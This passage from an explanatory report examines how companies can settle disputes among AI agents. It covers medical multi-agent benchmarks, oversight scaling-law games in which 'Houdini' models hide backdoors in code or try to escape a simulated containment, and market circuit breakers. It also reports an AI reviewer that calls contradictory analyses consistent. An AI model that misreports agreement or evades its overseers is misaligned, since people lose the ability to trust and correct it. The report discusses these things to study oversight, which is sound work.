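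Kim and colleagues compared this system with other arrangements of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five healthcare benchmarks. The table shows four of them, with the margins of variation the paper reports.

| Benchmark | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to adversarial medical prompts | 64.6% ± 3.8 | 60.6% ± 2.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0% ± 2.1 | 91.3% ± 1.8 |
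| Medical triage decisions | 62.0% ± 2.2 | 57.1% ± 1.7 |
| Resisting manipulation through images | 90.3% ± 1.2 | 89.2% ± 1.9 |

Only the triage result clearly exceeds the margins. On three of the four, a single agent did at least as well as every rival multi-agent system, so the advantage doesn't come just from having several agents. On the fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, the paper defines the score as harmfulness, where lower is safer, but treats the tiered system's higher score as an improvement, so it's hard to conclude anything from that result. The same problem affects a test in which removing the lowest tier did the most damage, because that test also used MedSafetyBench.

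Kim and colleagues also varied which tiers had the strongest models. Putting the strongest at the bottom worked almost as well as using them everywhere, and putting the weakest there did worse, probably because the lowest tier decides whether anyone else sees a case. Garicano's arrangement does the opposite, putting the rarest knowledge at the top because experts' time is scarce. If this result holds up, a company that uses a cheap AI arbiter at the first level will fail to escalate cases that should have reached its manager.

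In a small additional study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. This supports keeping a person at the top, though the system still got four in ten cases wrong.

None of these scores measures how well the system settles disagreements. *DiscernBench* (2026) proposes a more direct measure. Three specialist agents, one each for policy, hidden harm and oversight, recommend a decision, and a fourth agent makes the final one. The benchmark scores the fourth agent only on cases where the specialists don't all agree, and compares it with a simple majority vote on the same cases.

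An AI arbiter can have a high overall score and still settle disputes poorly. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. If the agents agreed on 800 of those decisions and the arbiter got 780 of the 800 right, it got only 120 of the 200 disputes right. Its accuracy on disputes is then 60%, and a vote might do better.

The medical audit shows how an AI reviewer can fail at this job. When the agents linked the skull sign to opposite rotations, the reviewer wrote that their analyses were consistent and included the contradiction in the final answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* found unresolved conflicts in 9.3% of cases examined, with rates of about 12% in two sets of medical image questions and about 5% in two sets of text questions. In one system, 4.7% of first reviews left a conflict unresolved, compared with 82.2% of third-round analyses. The low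 overall rate suggests that few cases reached a third round. Those were probably hard cases, but more discussion clearly didn't resolve most of them.

### When the agents outgrow their overseer

An AI arbiter that works today may stop working when the company upgrades its agents. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code.

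The study uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win ten out of 11 games. Engels and colleagues related each model's rating in a game to its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They modelled skill in a game as flat at low general ability, then rising with general ability, then flat again once further ability stops helping.

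They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points above that of the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find the flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

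Debate looks best only because a judge choosing between two sides can be right half the time by guessing. In every game, success fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Adding a layer of AI arbiters can help if the task favours the overseer, but it can make oversight worse if the task doesn't. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the task gives the overseer a 400-point head start. Overseeing a system 400 points more capable then succeeds 50% of the time in a single step. With an intermediate system midway between the two, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time,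 and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

The retailer shouldn't read these figures as error rates for stock disputes, because the Houdinis were instructed to defeat the Guards, while the purchasing agent is only working from a delivery note. Engels and colleagues also caution that the games are simple and that a model prompted to deceive isn't the same as a deceptive model. But the trend matters whenever agents gain from winning disputes, because a more capable agent can argue a bad case better. When the retailer upgrades its agents, it should retest the AI arbiter on disputes with known answers before relying on it again.

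### Stopping before anyone can decide

Some disputes cause damage before any arbiter can act. Suppose the retailer sells lamps in its own web shop and on an outside marketplace, and tells each shop's pricing agent to stay 2% below the lowest price it can find. If the agents take turns cutting prices, with one cut every second, the price halves in about 35 seconds. A ruling that takes six minutes would come too late, but a program that freezes both prices after a 10% fall would act within six seconds.

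US financial markets used a stop of this kind during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The crash involved the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Many traders had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price lower and trigger more orders. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the exchange's system is designed to interrupt such a cascade with a five-second pause, during which traders can submit new orders to match the waiting ones.

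The pause began at 2:45 p.m., and CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the E-mini stopped falling then and rallied for the rest of the session. CME had an interest in crediting its own system, but FIA also reports, citing regulators' staff, that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

The five-second pause was too short for people to discuss what a contract was worth, but it restored trading by giving buyers time to arrive. The number of orders waiting near the market price remained much lower than before, so the market still could not absorb large sales as well as it had.

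It also covered only one market. CME Group noted that the market for the underlying shares had no equivalent and kept falling steeply after the E-mini had stopped. The CFTC and SEC's staff report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes two separate shortages of buyers, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. Exchanges later cancelled many trades made at extreme prices, and people had to decide which ones. Similarly, if the retailer froze only the web shop's price, the marketplace agent could keep cutting.

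A brief pause works only if the problem passes by itself. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market. Later, BloombergQuint reports, heavy selling after an unusual midweek closure triggered 40 automatic pauses in six minutes. If every stop at the retailer opened a new case, 40 stops would take the manager four hours. Repeated stops with the same cause should go to her as one case, and the actions should stay frozen until she rules.

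### An order for choosing

The retailer should start with automatic stops, because they limit the harm while it works on the other remedies. It can then reduce the number of cases, first with remedies that prevent disputes and then with those that decide them. The table continues the example, assuming that the shared record ends 30% of disputes, that the agents can work in two groups of 20, and that rules then settle 40% of the remaining disputes.

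| Step | Cases per hour for the manager | Decisions that people still make |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stops | 19.5 | Which actions to freeze, at what limit, and when to restart |
| Shared record | 13.7 | Who may change an entry, and what its terms mean |
| Two groups of agents | 6.7 | Which agents must deal with each other, and how groups share budgets |
| Rules from past rulings | 4.0 | Whether to approve, change or retire each rule |

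In this case, one person is enough. But if all 40 agents had to deal with one another, the record and the rules would leave the manager 8.2 cases an hour. Those cases would fill 82% of the manager's time, and the retailer would have to choose between a second person and an AI arbiter.

An AI arbiter can't take over disputes about definitions or goals, because those have to go to a person with authority. If several people share these cases, they have to decide who covers which subject and whose ruling prevails. If a case needs knowledge from several fields, the company also has to decide who combines the specialists' answers.

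For disputes with checkable answers, the retailer can compare the cost of an AI arbiter's errors with the cost of a second person. An AI arbiter that settled half of the 8.2 cases an hour with a 10% error rate would make about 3.3 errors in an eight-hour day. A second person at $48 an hour would cost $384 a day, so if they made no mistakes, hiring them would be worthwhile once the average error cost more than about $117. The AI arbiter is therefore cheaper for disputes over lamps, where a wrong figure costs $20, but not for the $10,000 Christmas order. People would still set that limit, hear appeals, check a sample of rulings, and decide when to take the arbiter out of service.
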